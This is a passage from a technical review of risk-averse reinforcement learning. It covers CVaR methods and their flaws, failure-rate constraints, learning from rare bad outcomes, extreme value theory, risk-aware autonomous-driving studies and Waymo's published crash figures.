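For several years many researchers preferred a different fix that Yinlam Chow and colleagues proposed in 2015. Their method adds the current risk level to the state instead of a budget. When the adversary multiplies the probability of a branch, the level in that branch rises by the same factor, just as it rose from 10% to 100% at the roadblock. The level always lies between 0 and 1, so it is easier to handle than a budget, and a single calculation seemed to give the best policy for every starting level.

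Hau and colleagues proved that the method can give the wrong answer however finely it divides the levels. Their counterexample has two equally likely starting states. In one, the return is 10. In the other, the system chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble that returns 100 with 60% probability and −50 otherwise. At a level of 50%, the certain option gives a CVaR of 0. With the gamble, the worst half consists of the 20% of all runs that return −50 and another 30% that return 10, so CVaR is −14. The best achievable value is therefore 0, but the method gives 4.

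The method gets the order of moves wrong. In the definition of CVaR, the system commits to a policy and the adversary then reweights the outcomes, but the method lets the system choose its action after seeing the adversary's weights. If the adversary puts all the weight on the state with the choice, the system takes the gamble, which averages 40. The adversary does best by putting 60% of the weight on that state, and both actions then give 4. The method can therefore pick the gamble, whose true CVaR is −14.

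The recursion gives the right CVaR for a fixed policy, which may be why nobody noticed the error for so long. Hau and colleagues list several algorithms that rely on the faulty step, as well as an application to motion planning for automated vehicles. The error does not affect methods with a running budget.

Godbout and Durand show that no algorithm can always find a single policy that works for every starting level if the policy uses only the state and the current level. In their example, runs that start at levels of 25%, 50% and 75% all reach the same state with the same current level of 50%, but each needs a different action there. They recommend training a separate policy for each level of caution. A budget makes separate policies unnecessary, because different starting levels lead to different targets.

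### Limits on harm

Constrained objectives maximise the average outcome subject to a separate condition that limits risk. In *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes*, Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2020) maximise the average return while keeping the probability of ever reaching a failure state below a threshold. Failure ends the run, as when a robot is destroyed.

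The best policy may have to choose at random, which is awkward in medicine. If scrapes are limited to 2% of trips, a car that always uses the gateway exceeds the limit, and a car that always parks gets a return of 7. A car that randomly chooses the gateway on 40% of trips scrapes on exactly 2% and gets an average return of 7.4.

A limit also works like an extra penalty whose size the algorithm calculates. Using the gateway on every trip adds 1 point to the average and 5 scrapes per 100 trips. An extra penalty of 20 points per scrape would exactly cancel that gain, so a limit of 2% works like raising the penalty for a scrape from 40 points to 60. The designer has to decide how many scrapes are acceptable, but doesn't have to guess the extra penalty.

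As with CVaR, enforcing the limit requires keeping track of what has already happened. In an example from Brázdil and colleagues, the limit is 60% and the chosen action fails half the time. If the system survives, its later risk r must satisfy 0.5 + 0.5 × r ≤ 0.6, so the limit for the rest of the run is 20%. The limit can also loosen. If a run has a 90% chance of being completely safe, a 10% limit for the whole run allows certain failure in the other 10% of cases. A designer who finds that unacceptable needs a limit at each state as well as one for the whole run.

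Their algorithm searches a tree of possible futures, estimates the return and the risk at the ends of the branches, and then solves a small optimisation problem to choose the probabilities of the next actions. In the smallest of four simulated mazes, where traps can destroy the robot, the results were:

| Failure limit | Share of runs that failed | Average return | Average return of surviving runs |
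|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 10% | 9.4% | 46.8 | 53.7 |
| 25% | 19.6% | 52.4 | 70.0 |

Here the robot earned 12 more points on average but was destroyed in nearly one run in five. The algorithm stayed within its limit in all the reported tests, but it cannot guarantee this because it relies on learned estimates. An older algorithm without those estimates failed in about 65% of runs in the third maze despite a limit of 10%. In the largest maze, the average return was higher with a 10% limit (1,311) than with no limit (1,276), probably because the search wasted less effort on dangerous paths.

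A limit of zero produced odd behaviour in one maze, where the robot's movements were slightly random and the only direct way to the gold risked a slip into a trap. After the researchers did some tuning, the robot learned to circle through four safe cells until a random slip carried it past the trap.

### Which objective suits which problem?

A failure limit suits harm that is clear-cut and similar in severity, such as a collision with a pedestrian, if someone with the authority can set an acceptable rate. It is less suitable for fraud, because a limit on the number of successful frauds treats a $50 loss the same as a $5 million one. CVaR accounts for the size of losses and also works as a constraint, so a bank could maximise its average profit while keeping the CVaR of its fraud losses under a limit.

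Static risk measures suit problems with a natural beginning and end where the final result is what matters, such as one trip or one course of treatment. Iterated measures are easier to justify when the people responsible can change their minds along the way. For example, a doctor who takes over a patient halfway through treatment has no obvious reason to keep the level of caution someone else set at the start. A payment system that runs indefinitely has no natural starting point for a static measure, but its designer can create one by measuring risk over each day or month.

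Entropic risk is the easiest of the cautious objectives to compute, since it needs neither a budget nor a commitment. It is a reasonable choice when losses have a known maximum and their units will not change. EVaR is also fairly easy to compute, because a computer can solve the entropic problem for many values of λ and keep the best result. The worst-case objective is best suited to tasks with small, bounded disturbances, such as Majumdar and Pavone's example of keeping a vehicle on a path it has already planned. The variance penalty is safe when returns are close to a normal distribution, but driving returns are not, because a car usually arrives and occasionally crashes.

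## Why is it hard to learn from rare bad outcomes?

A system learns to avoid bad outcomes from examples of them, and a more risk-averse objective leaves it with fewer examples. When α is 1%, CVaR is the average outcome of the worst 1% of runs, and the standard training method discards the other 99%.

That method is a policy gradient, which improves a policy in many small steps. The policy is usually a neural network that takes in the state and gives a probability for each possible action. As Greenberg and colleagues describe it, each step works like this:

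1. Run the current policy N times and record the return R of every run.
2. Rank the returns and find q, their quantile at level α.
3. Keep the runs that returned q or less and drop the rest.
4. Adjust the network so that the actions in each remaining run become less likely, in proportion to how far R fell below q.

In symbols, the adjustment follows the direction

(1/(αN)) × sum over the remaining runs of (R − q) × ∇ ln P(actions in the run).

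P is the probability that the policy gives to those actions, and ∇ is the gradient, the change in the network's parameters that would raise ln P fastest. Since R − q is never above zero, the update only makes the actions in the worst runs less likely, without directly reinforcing those in the best runs.

Suppose a car early in its training chooses between the narrow gateway and the street by tossing a coin. In a batch of 400 trips, about 10 end in a scrape and return −30, 200 take the street and return 7, and 190 get through the gateway and return 10. At α = 5%, the 20th worst trip returns 7, so q is 7. Each scrape has a weight of −37 and each street trip has a weight of 0, so the update correctly makes the gateway less likely.

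At α = 1%, only the worst four trips in a batch count. These are nearly always all scrapes, so q is −30, every weight is zero and the policy doesn't change. Lowering α to make the car more cautious therefore almost stops it from learning caution, because it learns only from batches with fewer than four scrapes, about one in a hundred.

Even without ties, four runs are very few to learn from. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* gives the effective sample size for CVaR as the tail share times the number of runs, which is 4 here. The run at the quantile itself has zero weight, so only three of the four change the policy. To learn from 400 bad runs at each step, a designer would need a batch of 40,000 runs.

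### Blindness to success

Discarding the good runs also hides good strategies from the agent. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success" and demonstrate it in their simulated maze. The short path past the guard has the best average return, while the long path has the best CVaR. An agent that never reaches the goal loses 32 points for its steps.

The agent trained to maximise CVaR at 5% in batches of 400 runs, so it learned from at most the 20 worst runs in each batch. At first, about 70% of runs took the short path and 10% took the long one. The agent soon learned to avoid the guard, and by about the 15th batch up to half of its runs took the long path. But none of those runs were ever among the worst 20, so the agent never learned that the long path was good.

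From around the tenth batch, the worst 20 runs in most batches reached neither the guard nor the target. They all returned −32, so the weights were zero. The policy still drifted for a while because the training software carries over part of each earlier update. The final agent stayed away from the guard and scored −32 on average. Its CVaR of −32 was better than a risk-neutral agent's −63, so training did improve the objective, but −7 was possible.

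The policy stays stuck because of what Greenberg and colleagues call a tail barrier. A policy has a tail barrier of width β if the worst fraction β of its returns are all equal. When β is larger than α, the α-quantile of a batch's returns normally equals this shared value. Every run then either has a return above the quantile and is dropped, or has a return equal to it and gets a weight of zero. The policy does not change, so the next batch comes from the same distribution and the same thing happens again.

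Only an unusually lucky batch, with less than a share α of its runs in the flat stretch, can end the deadlock. Greenberg and colleagues prove that

P(at least one such batch in n steps) ≤ n × e^(−2N(β − α)²).

With 400 runs per batch, α = 5% and a barrier of 25%, the exponent is −32. Even over a million steps, the chance of escape is below one in ten million. In the maze, the barrier reached 90%. Larger batches make escape even less likely, because the batch size N is in the exponent and a large batch is less likely to be unusual.

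The bound is informative only for wide barriers. For the car that tosses a coin, the barrier is 2.5% wide and α is 1%. The bound puts the chance of escape per batch at no more than 84%, but the true chance is about 1%. The argument also requires exactly equal returns. Earlier proofs that CVaR policy gradients converge assumed continuous rewards, which rules out the ties that uneventful runs produce.

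### Starting risk-neutral and seeking out hard conditions

Greenberg and colleagues propose a two-part remedy. The first part is to start with α at 100%, which is risk-neutral training, and lower it steadily to its target over the first 80% of the training steps. In the maze experiment, which used 250 steps, α was 52.5% at step 100 and reached its 5% target at step 200. The agent therefore learns from successful runs while it is still trying different routes.

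Starting risk-neutral and lowering the risk level during training failed on its own. The agent learned the short path while it was risk-neutral, and by the time the risk level was low, it no longer tried the long path and so could not learn it. Starting from a fully trained risk-neutral policy has the same drawback.

The second part makes hard conditions more common in training. A sampler controls some features of the environment, in this case how often a guard appears and how much it takes. After each batch, the sampler shifts its settings towards the conditions in the worst runs. A fifth of the runs keep the original settings, so the agent still trains on the full range of conditions.

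Each run then gets a weight to correct for the distortion. If the sampler raised the chance of a guard from 20% to 60%, a run with a guard would count for a third (0.2/0.6) and a run without one would count double (0.8/0.4). Greenberg and colleagues limit the weights to between 1/5 and 5, so conditions that the sampler has made far more common can still count for more than their true share. This may partly explain why oversampling kept the agent cautious while its level α was still high.

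Oversampling alone also failed, because the agent remained blind to the long path. Only the combination learned it:

| Training method in the maze | Average return | CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral policy gradient | 4 | −63 |
| Standard CVaR policy gradient | −32 | −32 |
| Gradual tightening with oversampling | 2 | −7 |

The Driving Game is a harder test, with α at 1%. The agent's car follows another car for 30 seconds and should stay close without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the lead car randomly drives straight, speeds up, slows down, changes lanes or brakes hard. The chance of hard braking is only 0.2% each time, so it happens in about 4% of runs. The agent sees the lead car's position and speed with a 0.7-second delay, and every half second it steers, accelerates, brakes or carries on as before.

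The combined method cut the CVaR cost by 28% compared with the other methods. This cost covers falling behind, leaving the lane and jerky driving as well as crashes, so the reduction does not mean 28% fewer crashes. The combined method's car kept a safer distance, used the accelerator and brake less, and avoided the rare collisions that the risk-neutral car had. The standard CVaR method did worse than the risk-neutral one, even when judged by CVaR.

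In a third simulation, where the agent rents servers to handle rare surges in demand, the combined method had a CVaR cost 17% lower than the standard CVaR method and 44% lower than the risk-neutral method. Its average cost was only 7% higher than that of the risk-neutral method.

The main limitation is that somebody must control the training conditions. This is easy in a simulator and sometimes possible on real roads, where a company could collect more data at dangerous hours. But a hospital cannot arrange for more patients to react badly to a drug. In offline learning, designers can give more weight to the hard cases already in the records, but they cannot create new ones.

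A simulator does not always solve the problem either. Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024) point out in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* that designers may not know which conditions to make harder, for example when a large portfolio contains complicated options. Greenberg and colleagues' sampler automatically identifies which changes make conditions more dangerous, but the designer still has to choose which features it can vary.

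### Using every run

Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Return Capping* that gradual tightening can also leave training stuck at the risk-neutral policy when the best cautious policy is very different. Their method keeps every run but caps the high returns. They prove that maximising the average capped return also gives the best CVaR if the cap equals the α-quantile of returns under the policy with the best CVaR.

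In the gateway example at α = 10%, the best policy is to park in the street, which always returns 7, so the right cap is 7. With this cap, the gateway averages 0.95 × 7 − 0.05 × 30 = 5.15 and the street averages 7, so the car parks in the street. All 400 trips have contributed to the decision.

The right cap is hard to set because it depends on the policy that training has yet to find. Mead and colleagues estimate the cap from recent batches and set a minimum a little above the CVaR of a policy that does nothing. In the gateway example, the estimate need not be precise, since any cap between −30 and about 8.9 leads to the right choice. At a cap of 10 the car would go back to the gateway, and at −30 all trips would look the same.

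Luo (2024) argues in *Policy Learning under Uncertainty and Risk* that caution often matters only in some states. The paper's policy is therefore a mixture of a risk-neutral part, which can learn from all the runs, and an adjustable part that adds caution. Mead and colleagues object that this helps most when the risk-neutral and cautious policies agree in much of the environment, which designers cannot generally assume.

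*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) uses the fact that CVaR at level α is the average of all the quantiles from level 0 to α. For the gateway at α = 10%, the quantiles are −30 from level 0 to 5% and 10 from 5% to 10%, so the CVaR is their average, −10.

This is useful because a system can learn quantiles with a Bellman-like recursion that uses every step of every run. Luo and Delage add the gradient from this recursion to the usual CVaR gradient. The objective is still CVaR, but good runs now influence the policy. As with a running budget, the system tracks the rewards so far to work out which quantile level applies at each point in a run.

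They tested the method on three simulated tasks, with 20 runs per update and ten repetitions:

- In a maze with α = 10%, the short path crosses a cell with a very noisy reward. The standard CVaR method learned nothing useful. Return capping found high returns but did not settle on the safe path in every repetition, even though the researchers supplied the correct cap. The new method reliably learned the safe path.
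- In a moon landing with α = 20%, touching down on the right adds a random bonus or penalty that averages zero. Only the new method came to land on the left nearly every time.
- In a balancing task, also with α = 20%, one side of the track has noisy rewards. The standard method avoided that side but learned slowly. Return capping learned quickly but did not consistently avoid it. The new method did both.

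These results are good evidence that the method wastes less data, but weaker evidence about how it handles catastrophes, because levels of 10% and 20% are mild and because the noise averages zero, so avoiding it gives up little average reward. Luo and Delage do not establish whether the quantile part always converges. They suggest reducing its weight to zero late in training, so that the final stage uses only the ordinary CVaR method.

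### Learning the whole distribution

Many RL systems estimate the average return that follows each action in each state. Distributional RL estimates the whole distribution of returns, usually as a list of quantiles. A designer can then calculate CVaR from the lowest quantiles.

Suppose a car in the lane before the gateway stores five quantiles of its future return: 0, 6, 8, 10 and 12. It drives on, earns 1 point and reaches the gateway, where its stored quantiles are −30, 8, 10, 10 and 10. Adding the point just earned, and leaving out discounting, gives five equally likely outcomes for the lane: −29, 9, 11, 11 and 11. With a step size of 1, the rule is to add to each stored value its own level minus the share of outcomes below it:

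| Level | Stored value | Share of outcomes below it | Change | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 30% | 6 | 0.2 | +0.1 | 6.1 |
| 50% | 8 | 0.2 | +0.3 | 8.3 |
| 70% | 10 | 0.4 | +0.3 | 10.3 |
| 90% | 12 | 1.0 | −0.1 | 11.9 |

A value stops drifting when the share of outcomes below it matches its level, which makes it a quantile. The update changes each value separately, so a network can produce quantiles in the wrong order, such as a 30% value below the 10% value. Luo and Delage prevent this by having the network produce the lowest value and then a series of nonnegative increases.

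Storing the distribution doesn't make rare events easier to learn. With five quantiles, the lowest is at the 10% level. If the car scrapes on 5% of trips, all five values for the gateway end up near 10 and the scrape disappears from the estimate. With 20 quantiles, the lowest is at 2.5%, which is low enough to capture the scrape, but its value changes slowly. Each clean trip raises it by 0.025 and each scrape lowers it by 0.975, so it falls by an average of 0.025 per trip and takes about 1,600 trips to get from 10 to −30. Policy B, which fails once in 10,000 runs, would need more than 5,000 quantiles to capture its failures.

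Greenberg and colleagues also tried distributional RL in their maze. A risk-neutral version had an average return of 3 and a CVaR of −73. When they had this version choose actions by CVaR only after training, the average fell to −32 and CVaR rose to −39. The stored distributions were wrong for this purpose because they described the returns the agent would get if its later choices were risk-neutral. Using CVaR during training as well corrected this, but the agent then scored −32 on both measures, the same as the standard CVaR policy gradient.

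### Extrapolating from milder losses

Extreme value theory, which extrapolates from bad outcomes to worse ones, works with losses instead of returns. The underlying theorem covers a wide class of distributions. It states that the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold u approximately follow one family of curves, the generalised Pareto distributions:

P(excess is more than y) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

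Here σ is the scale and ξ is the shape, which determines how heavy the tail is. For heavy tails, ξ is 1 divided by the tail index, so fraud losses with a tail index of 0.65 have a ξ of about 1.5.

Davar and colleagues use this to estimate CVaR during training. They choose a threshold, record by how much each larger loss exceeds it, fit the curve to those excesses and calculate CVaR from the curve. One way to fit it needs only the mean m and the variance v of the excesses. Then ξ = ½ × (1 − m²/v), and the CVaR of the losses is

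u + m × (1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ),

where s is the share of runs above the threshold divided by α.

With 2,000 runs and α = 0.2%, only four runs are in the tail. If 400 runs exceed the threshold, the estimate uses those 400 instead of four. Dividing the share of runs above the threshold by α gives s = 0.2/0.002 = 100. If the excesses have a mean of 10 points and a variance of 500, the shape parameter ξ is 0.4 and CVaR is about 143 points above the threshold.

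Davar and colleagues tested the method with these numbers of runs on artificial losses for which they knew the best policy. The method approached that policy faster than averaging the four worst losses did, and its advantage grew as the tail became heavier. The test favoured the method because the losses came from exactly the family of curves it fits. In a financial simulation with more realistic losses, the method was again more accurate than plain averaging, but neither reached the best policy.

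Their method had to estimate each policy parameter's effect on CVaR separately, which is impractical for a neural network. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, instead differentiated the CVaR formula directly, so one calculation gives the gradient for all the parameters.

The main test is a simulated hedging problem. A firm has sold an option that lets the buyer purchase a share for 140 after 63 trading days. The share now costs 100, so the option will probably expire worthless. But the price has roughly a 2.5% chance of jumping, typically by about half, and the firm then has to pay out. Each day, a network with nearly 10,000 parameters sets how many shares the firm should hold to offset that risk.

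Pérez Mendoza and Godin trained two networks of the same design on the same simulated price paths. Both minimised the average loss over the worst 0.1% of paths. One estimated it by plain averaging and the other by extreme value theory. They then tested the networks on 100,000 new paths, and on 3,000 paths that they selected because the option's payout was in its top 0.1%. Negative numbers in the table are gains:

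| Loss after hedging | Plain averaging | Extreme value theory |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paths: mean | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| Ordinary paths: 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 |
| Ordinary paths: largest | 50.09 | 48.80 |
| Extreme paths: mean | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| Extreme paths: 95th percentile | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Extreme paths: largest | 114.27 | 84.36 |

On the extreme paths, extreme value theory cut the mean loss by 43% without visibly worsening results on ordinary ones. It also made early training faster and steadier. But after about 20 of the 50 training rounds, the two methods had a similar CVaR on validation data, and both were designed to minimise CVaR. The large difference appears only on paths selected by payout size, and Pérez Mendoza and Godin caution against reading it as an equal reduction in overall risk.

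The network that used extreme value theory did better on the extreme paths every time the comparison was repeated, with 50,000 to 400,000 training paths. But more paths did not steadily improve either network, which leaves some doubt about whether a shortage of extreme examples explains the difference.

### When extrapolation fails

If the threshold is too low, the excesses include ordinary losses that don't follow the curve, and if it is too high, too few excesses remain to fit the curve reliably. Both hedging studies use a series of statistical tests to choose the threshold, and fall back on plain averaging if no threshold passes. Pérez Mendoza and Godin acknowledge that passing doesn't prove the curve is right. The tests also have the least data on the largest losses, where the curve matters most.

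Small errors in the fit can greatly change estimates far out in the tail. In the example with 2,000 runs, a variance of 200 instead of 500 would lower ξ to 0.25 and the CVaR estimate from 143 to 96 points above the threshold. A few extreme runs can change the variance that much. In *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) try to reduce this instability by adding reweighted runs from earlier versions of the policy. They use extreme value theory to constrain a far quantile of the total cost instead of its average.

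Very heavy tails are a more serious problem because the formula for ξ based on the mean and variance always gives a value below ½, whatever the data. It suits losses with a tail index above 2, but the estimates for fraud, cyber and operational losses that Chen and Wang collected are all below 2. Where the tail is so heavy that CVaR is infinite, the formula would still lead to a finite and falsely reassuring estimate of CVaR. Other ways of fitting the curve can detect a ξ above ½.

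Extrapolation also assumes that the worst losses are larger versions of the milder ones. This was true in the hedging simulation, where about 1,200 of every 50,000 training paths contained a price jump, so the training data included the cause of the extreme losses. But a car's delays and scrapes may give little indication of how often it will fail to detect a pedestrian. Policy B is the extreme case because all its normal runs return 100.1, so there are no milder losses to fit a curve to before the first catastrophe.

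## What has risk aversion achieved in autonomous driving?

A driving system has to choose its speed, its distance from other road users and when to give way, often without being able to see the person it might hit or predict what they will do. Suppose a car has to cross a side street, and a parked van hides the traffic coming from the left. The car gains 20 points for crossing and loses 1 for every second it takes. At normal speed it needs 4 seconds and scores 16. If it creeps forward until it can see past the van, it needs 10 seconds and scores 10.

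A cyclist is behind the van on 5% of approaches, and a car at normal speed fails to stop in time for one in ten of these cyclists. The chance of a crash is therefore 0.5% per approach, and a crash gives a return of −500. A creeping car detects every cyclist in time.

| | Go | Creep forward |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 13.4 | 10 |
| CVaR at 5% | −35.6 | 10 |

A risk-neutral car proceeds if the chance of a crash is below about 1.2%. A car that maximises CVaR at 5% proceeds only if the chance is below 0.06%, a threshold twenty times lower.

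These rewards make a crash only as bad as about nine minutes of delay. If the engineers made a crash as bad as more than 20 minutes of delay, creeping would have the better average reward too. The 5% is harder to correct, because the car cannot count cyclists it cannot detect. CVaR does not help if the car wrongly estimates that nobody is there, which is why the CVaR agent of Löhr and colleagues drove into hazards it had few records of.

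### Disagreement as a warning sign

Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019), in *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, measured risk as disagreement among value estimates. Their system learned ten estimates of the return from different samples of its experience, and scored each action by

average estimate − 0.1 × variance of the ten estimates.

This penalises knowledge uncertainty but misses a small risk that all the estimates agree on. The vote among networks in Zhang, Cheung and colleagues' system has the same limitation.

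Pan and colleagues exposed the car to danger by letting an adversary take the controls for one step after every ten. The adversary chose actions to lower the car's return, favoring those on which its own estimates disagreed. They introduced it only after 550,000 training steps, because a car trained against it from the start earned no reward.

They tested the result on a simulated oval race track. The scores below are the penalties per run for getting stuck or damaging the car, so the best possible score is 0.

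| Training | Undisturbed | Random interference | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RL | −0.80 | −3.0 | −4.0 |
| Adversary, no risk term | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Random interference with risk term | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Adversary with risk term | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The risk term and the adversary worked best together. The scores don't measure crash rates, however, because a stuck car lost the same 2.5 points as a damaged one. During testing, the car chose its actions by the average estimate alone, so the risk term affected its driving only through training. The results therefore support training against an adversary at least as much as they support risk-averse driving.

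### One driver with adjustable caution

Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov (2019), in *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*, trained one network to drive at any level of caution. The network receives α, which sets the level of caution, as an extra input, and training uses a new random α for each run. The passenger or manufacturer could then change the car's caution without retraining the network.

Tang and colleagues simulated left turns across oncoming traffic and merges onto a highway. Other drivers randomly yielded, ignored the car or accelerated towards it. The network controlled only the car's acceleration. The car lost 50 points for a collision and got 0 if it never completed the manoeuvre. Raising the penalty to 1,000 had produced cars that often did not attempt the manoeuvre.

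The most informative tests used faster or denser traffic than the network was trained on. The table shows the range of results across six such settings, with 100 runs in each. DDPG is a standard risk-neutral method.

| Driver | Left turns: crashed | Left turns: completed | Merges: crashed | Merges: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.02 | 0% | 100% | 0–1% | 1–7% |
| α = 0.3 | 0% | 100% | 0–1% | 43–57% |
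| α = 0.6 | 0–3% | 97–100% | 0–2% | 70–94% |
| α = 1 | 15–26% | 74–85% | 8–18% | 76–92% |
| DDPG | 6–20% | 80–94% | 1–5% | 95–99% |

Caution was clearly better in left turns, but in merges the most cautious driver avoided crashes mainly by not merging, and the risk-neutral driver was arguably the most useful. Tang and colleagues describe the success rate as high without making an exception for merges.

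The setting α = 1 should be risk-neutral, but it is a poor baseline. It crashed in 15% of left turns even in the traffic it had trained on, while DDPG crashed in none. Comparing the cautious settings with α = 1 therefore exaggerates the benefit of caution.

There is also a problem with the formula. Tang and colleagues assume that returns follow a normal distribution, for which

CVaR at level α = average − (φ(z)/α) × standard deviation,

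where z is the α quantile of the standard normal distribution and φ is its density. Their printed formula uses φ(α)/Φ(α), where Φ is the cumulative distribution, and so puts α in the place of z. If their code did the same, the setting 0.02 was really CVaR at 51%, and the setting 1 was CVaR at 84%. The settings would still run from more to less cautious, but a manufacturer could not read them as shares of bad outcomes.

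Even the correct formula understates rare crashes. For the narrow gateway, it gives a CVaR at 5% of about −10 instead of −30.

Carmakers took an interest at about the same time. *A Risk-Averse Preview-based Q-Learning Algorithm* (Mazouchi, Nageshrao and Modares, 2021) presents a highway planner developed with funding from Ford, where Nageshrao worked. The planner divides the road ahead into cells and uses the car's sensors to predict which ones other vehicles will occupy. A low-risk cell might force the car to brake hard, while a high-risk cell carries a significant chance of a crash that no action can prevent. The planner applies an exponential objective to imagined drives through the cells, so it does not have to learn by taking risks on the road.

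### Risk measures with a safety filter

Many recent systems add a filter that checks each action before the car carries it out. The usual tool is a control barrier function, a formula for the safety margin h that is positive as long as the car is safe. The filter changes the chosen action as little as possible, subject to a rule such as

h at the next step ≥ (1 − λ) × h now.

With λ = 0.2, a margin of 10 may shrink to 8 in one step but not to 5. The car can approach another vehicle, but more and more slowly.

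*A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combined such a filter with CVaR at 25%. Five networks each estimate the distribution of returns. The system measures uncertainty due to chance by the spread within the tail of each network's distribution, and uncertainty due to limited knowledge by how much the networks' CVaR estimates differ. It loosens the filter when total uncertainty is low and tightens it when uncertainty is above the 95th percentile.

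The tests used a simulated junction without traffic lights. A violation was a collision or a breach of the traffic rules, and a car counted as frozen if it ran out of time. The busy left turn had denser traffic than the training runs.

| Method | Violations | Frozen | Speed | Violations, busy left turn | Speed, busy left turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard risk-neutral RL | 21.1% | 3.5% | 8.5 m/s | 35.3% | 8.7 m/s |
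| Best rival safety method | 11.5% | 0.0% | 8.7 m/s | 16.5% | 8.4 m/s |
| CVaR with adaptive filter | 4.5% | 3.2% | 7.3 m/s | 7.9% | 6.7 m/s |

The full system had far fewer violations than standard RL but was 14% slower, or 23% slower in the busy left turn. CVaR did not produce all of the improvement, since versions without the filter had violations in up to 15.5% of runs. The filter did not work well alone either, and with fixed strictness it left the car frozen in more than 78% of runs. The full system still failed at one junction in 22, which is far too often for real roads, even if the simulated traffic is unusually difficult.

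The car in *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Improved Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Chang, Renganathan and Ahmed, 2025) normally uses a relaxed filter and switches to a stricter CVaR filter only when its safety margin has been getting worse. A monitor counts the steps on which the margin condition falls short of a target δ and triggers the switch when there have been too many in a recent window.

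Good steps can offset a limited number of bad ones. Suppose the monitor allows 5 bad steps out of 20. If past margins did not fade in importance, the 15 good steps could offset 5 steps that each fell below zero by 3δ. Because they do fade, the worst case is that all the bad steps come last. If each step keeps 98% of the previous margin, each bad step can then fall below zero by only about 2.5δ. The proof also assumes that the car still has a safe action available, so it does not cover a pedestrian who appears too close for the car to stop.

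In the hardest simulated case, the car's estimate of the pedestrian's position could be off by about 5 metres. The car avoided a collision in 94–96% of 300 runs, so at least 12 runs ended in a collision.

### Risk levels that adapt to a crowd

*DiffCVaR* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lets the system learn how cautious to be about each obstacle. The tests used a simulated wheeled robot, not a car, crossing a 12-by-12-metre space among 20 moving obstacles that did not make way for it. At every step, the network outputs a movement, a risk level for each nearby obstacle and an extra safety distance. A filter based on CVaR then corrects the movement. The filter is part of the network during training, so the robot learns to drive with it.

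The robot collided in 2.6% of runs, compared with 41.8% for plain RL. Some of that difference came from a better way of processing what the robot sees:

| Version of the robot | Collisions |
|---|---|
| Plain RL | 41.8% |
| With the improved observation network | 19.6% |
| With a CVaR filter at fixed settings as well | 14.4% |
| With an adaptive safety distance as well | 7.6% |
| With adaptive risk levels as well | 2.6% |

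More than half of the reduction therefore came before any risk measure was used. It is unclear how much time the full system adds to a trip, because Wang and colleagues report its average trip as 6.86 seconds in one comparison and 14.42 seconds in another. With 30 obstacles, the trip took 16.25 seconds, compared with 5.85 seconds for plain RL, and the collision rate fell from 57.6% to 7.8%.

Wang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the chance of a safe trip. If the total risk allowed at each step is β, the chance of staying safe for K steps is at least (1 − β)^K. Their tests used β = 0.5 and ten steps a second, so the bound for a six-second trip is practically zero, as is a tighter bound they derive. A 95% guarantee for that trip would need β below 0.0009. The robot's low collision rate is therefore an experimental result that the proof does not guarantee. The simulator also gave the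 robot the exact uncertainty in each obstacle's movement, which no real sensor can provide.

*RiSE-Drive* (2026) applies CVaR to an end-to-end system, in which neural networks turn camera images directly into a planned path. The system generates several candidate paths, predicts a set of possible futures for each one and scores the outcomes. It then ranks the paths by combining each path's average score, the average of its worst scores and how much its scores vary between futures. With ten futures per path, a CVaR level of 5% rounds up to one future, so the system uses the worst 10%.

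The driving and robot tests by Pan, Tang, Li, Chang, Wang and their colleagues were all in simulation. Tang and colleagues came closest to a transfer when they moved their trained network from a simple two-dimensional simulator to CARLA, a more realistic one. In CARLA, left turns ended in a crash in none of 100 runs at α = 0.2 and in 42 at α = 1. Two searches in December 2026 found no tests of such methods on full-size cars, though some may exist.

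### What do deployed cars optimise?

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has published more about its system than about its objective. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three parts that share one underlying model: a driver, a simulator and a critic. The driver is trained in the simulator by RL, with rewards and penalties for its actions. The critic searches records of real trips for poor driving, and the company uses improved versions of those manoeuvres as training data. In the car, a separate validation layer checks each of the driver's proposed paths.

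Waymo does not mention CVaR or any other risk measure in this account, and gives no values for the rewards. It may use a risk measure without saying so. The validation layer is more like the filters in the simulation studies than like a risk-averse objective, because it can reject a dangerous path whatever return the driver expected from it. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) reports that Waymo released the account after deadly incidents involving pets.

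Other developers rely more on a single network. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of end-to-end systems. Waymo executive Thirumalai told Axios that Waymo had tried purely end-to-end systems and that they could not meet its safety standard at its scale of operation. Thirumalai has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The companies disagree about how to build and check the system, but a designer could use a risk measure with either approach.

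### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo estimates that, compared with average human drivers over the same distance in the same cities, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, 82% fewer with any injury and 82% fewer in which an airbag opened.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
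|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles crossing at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

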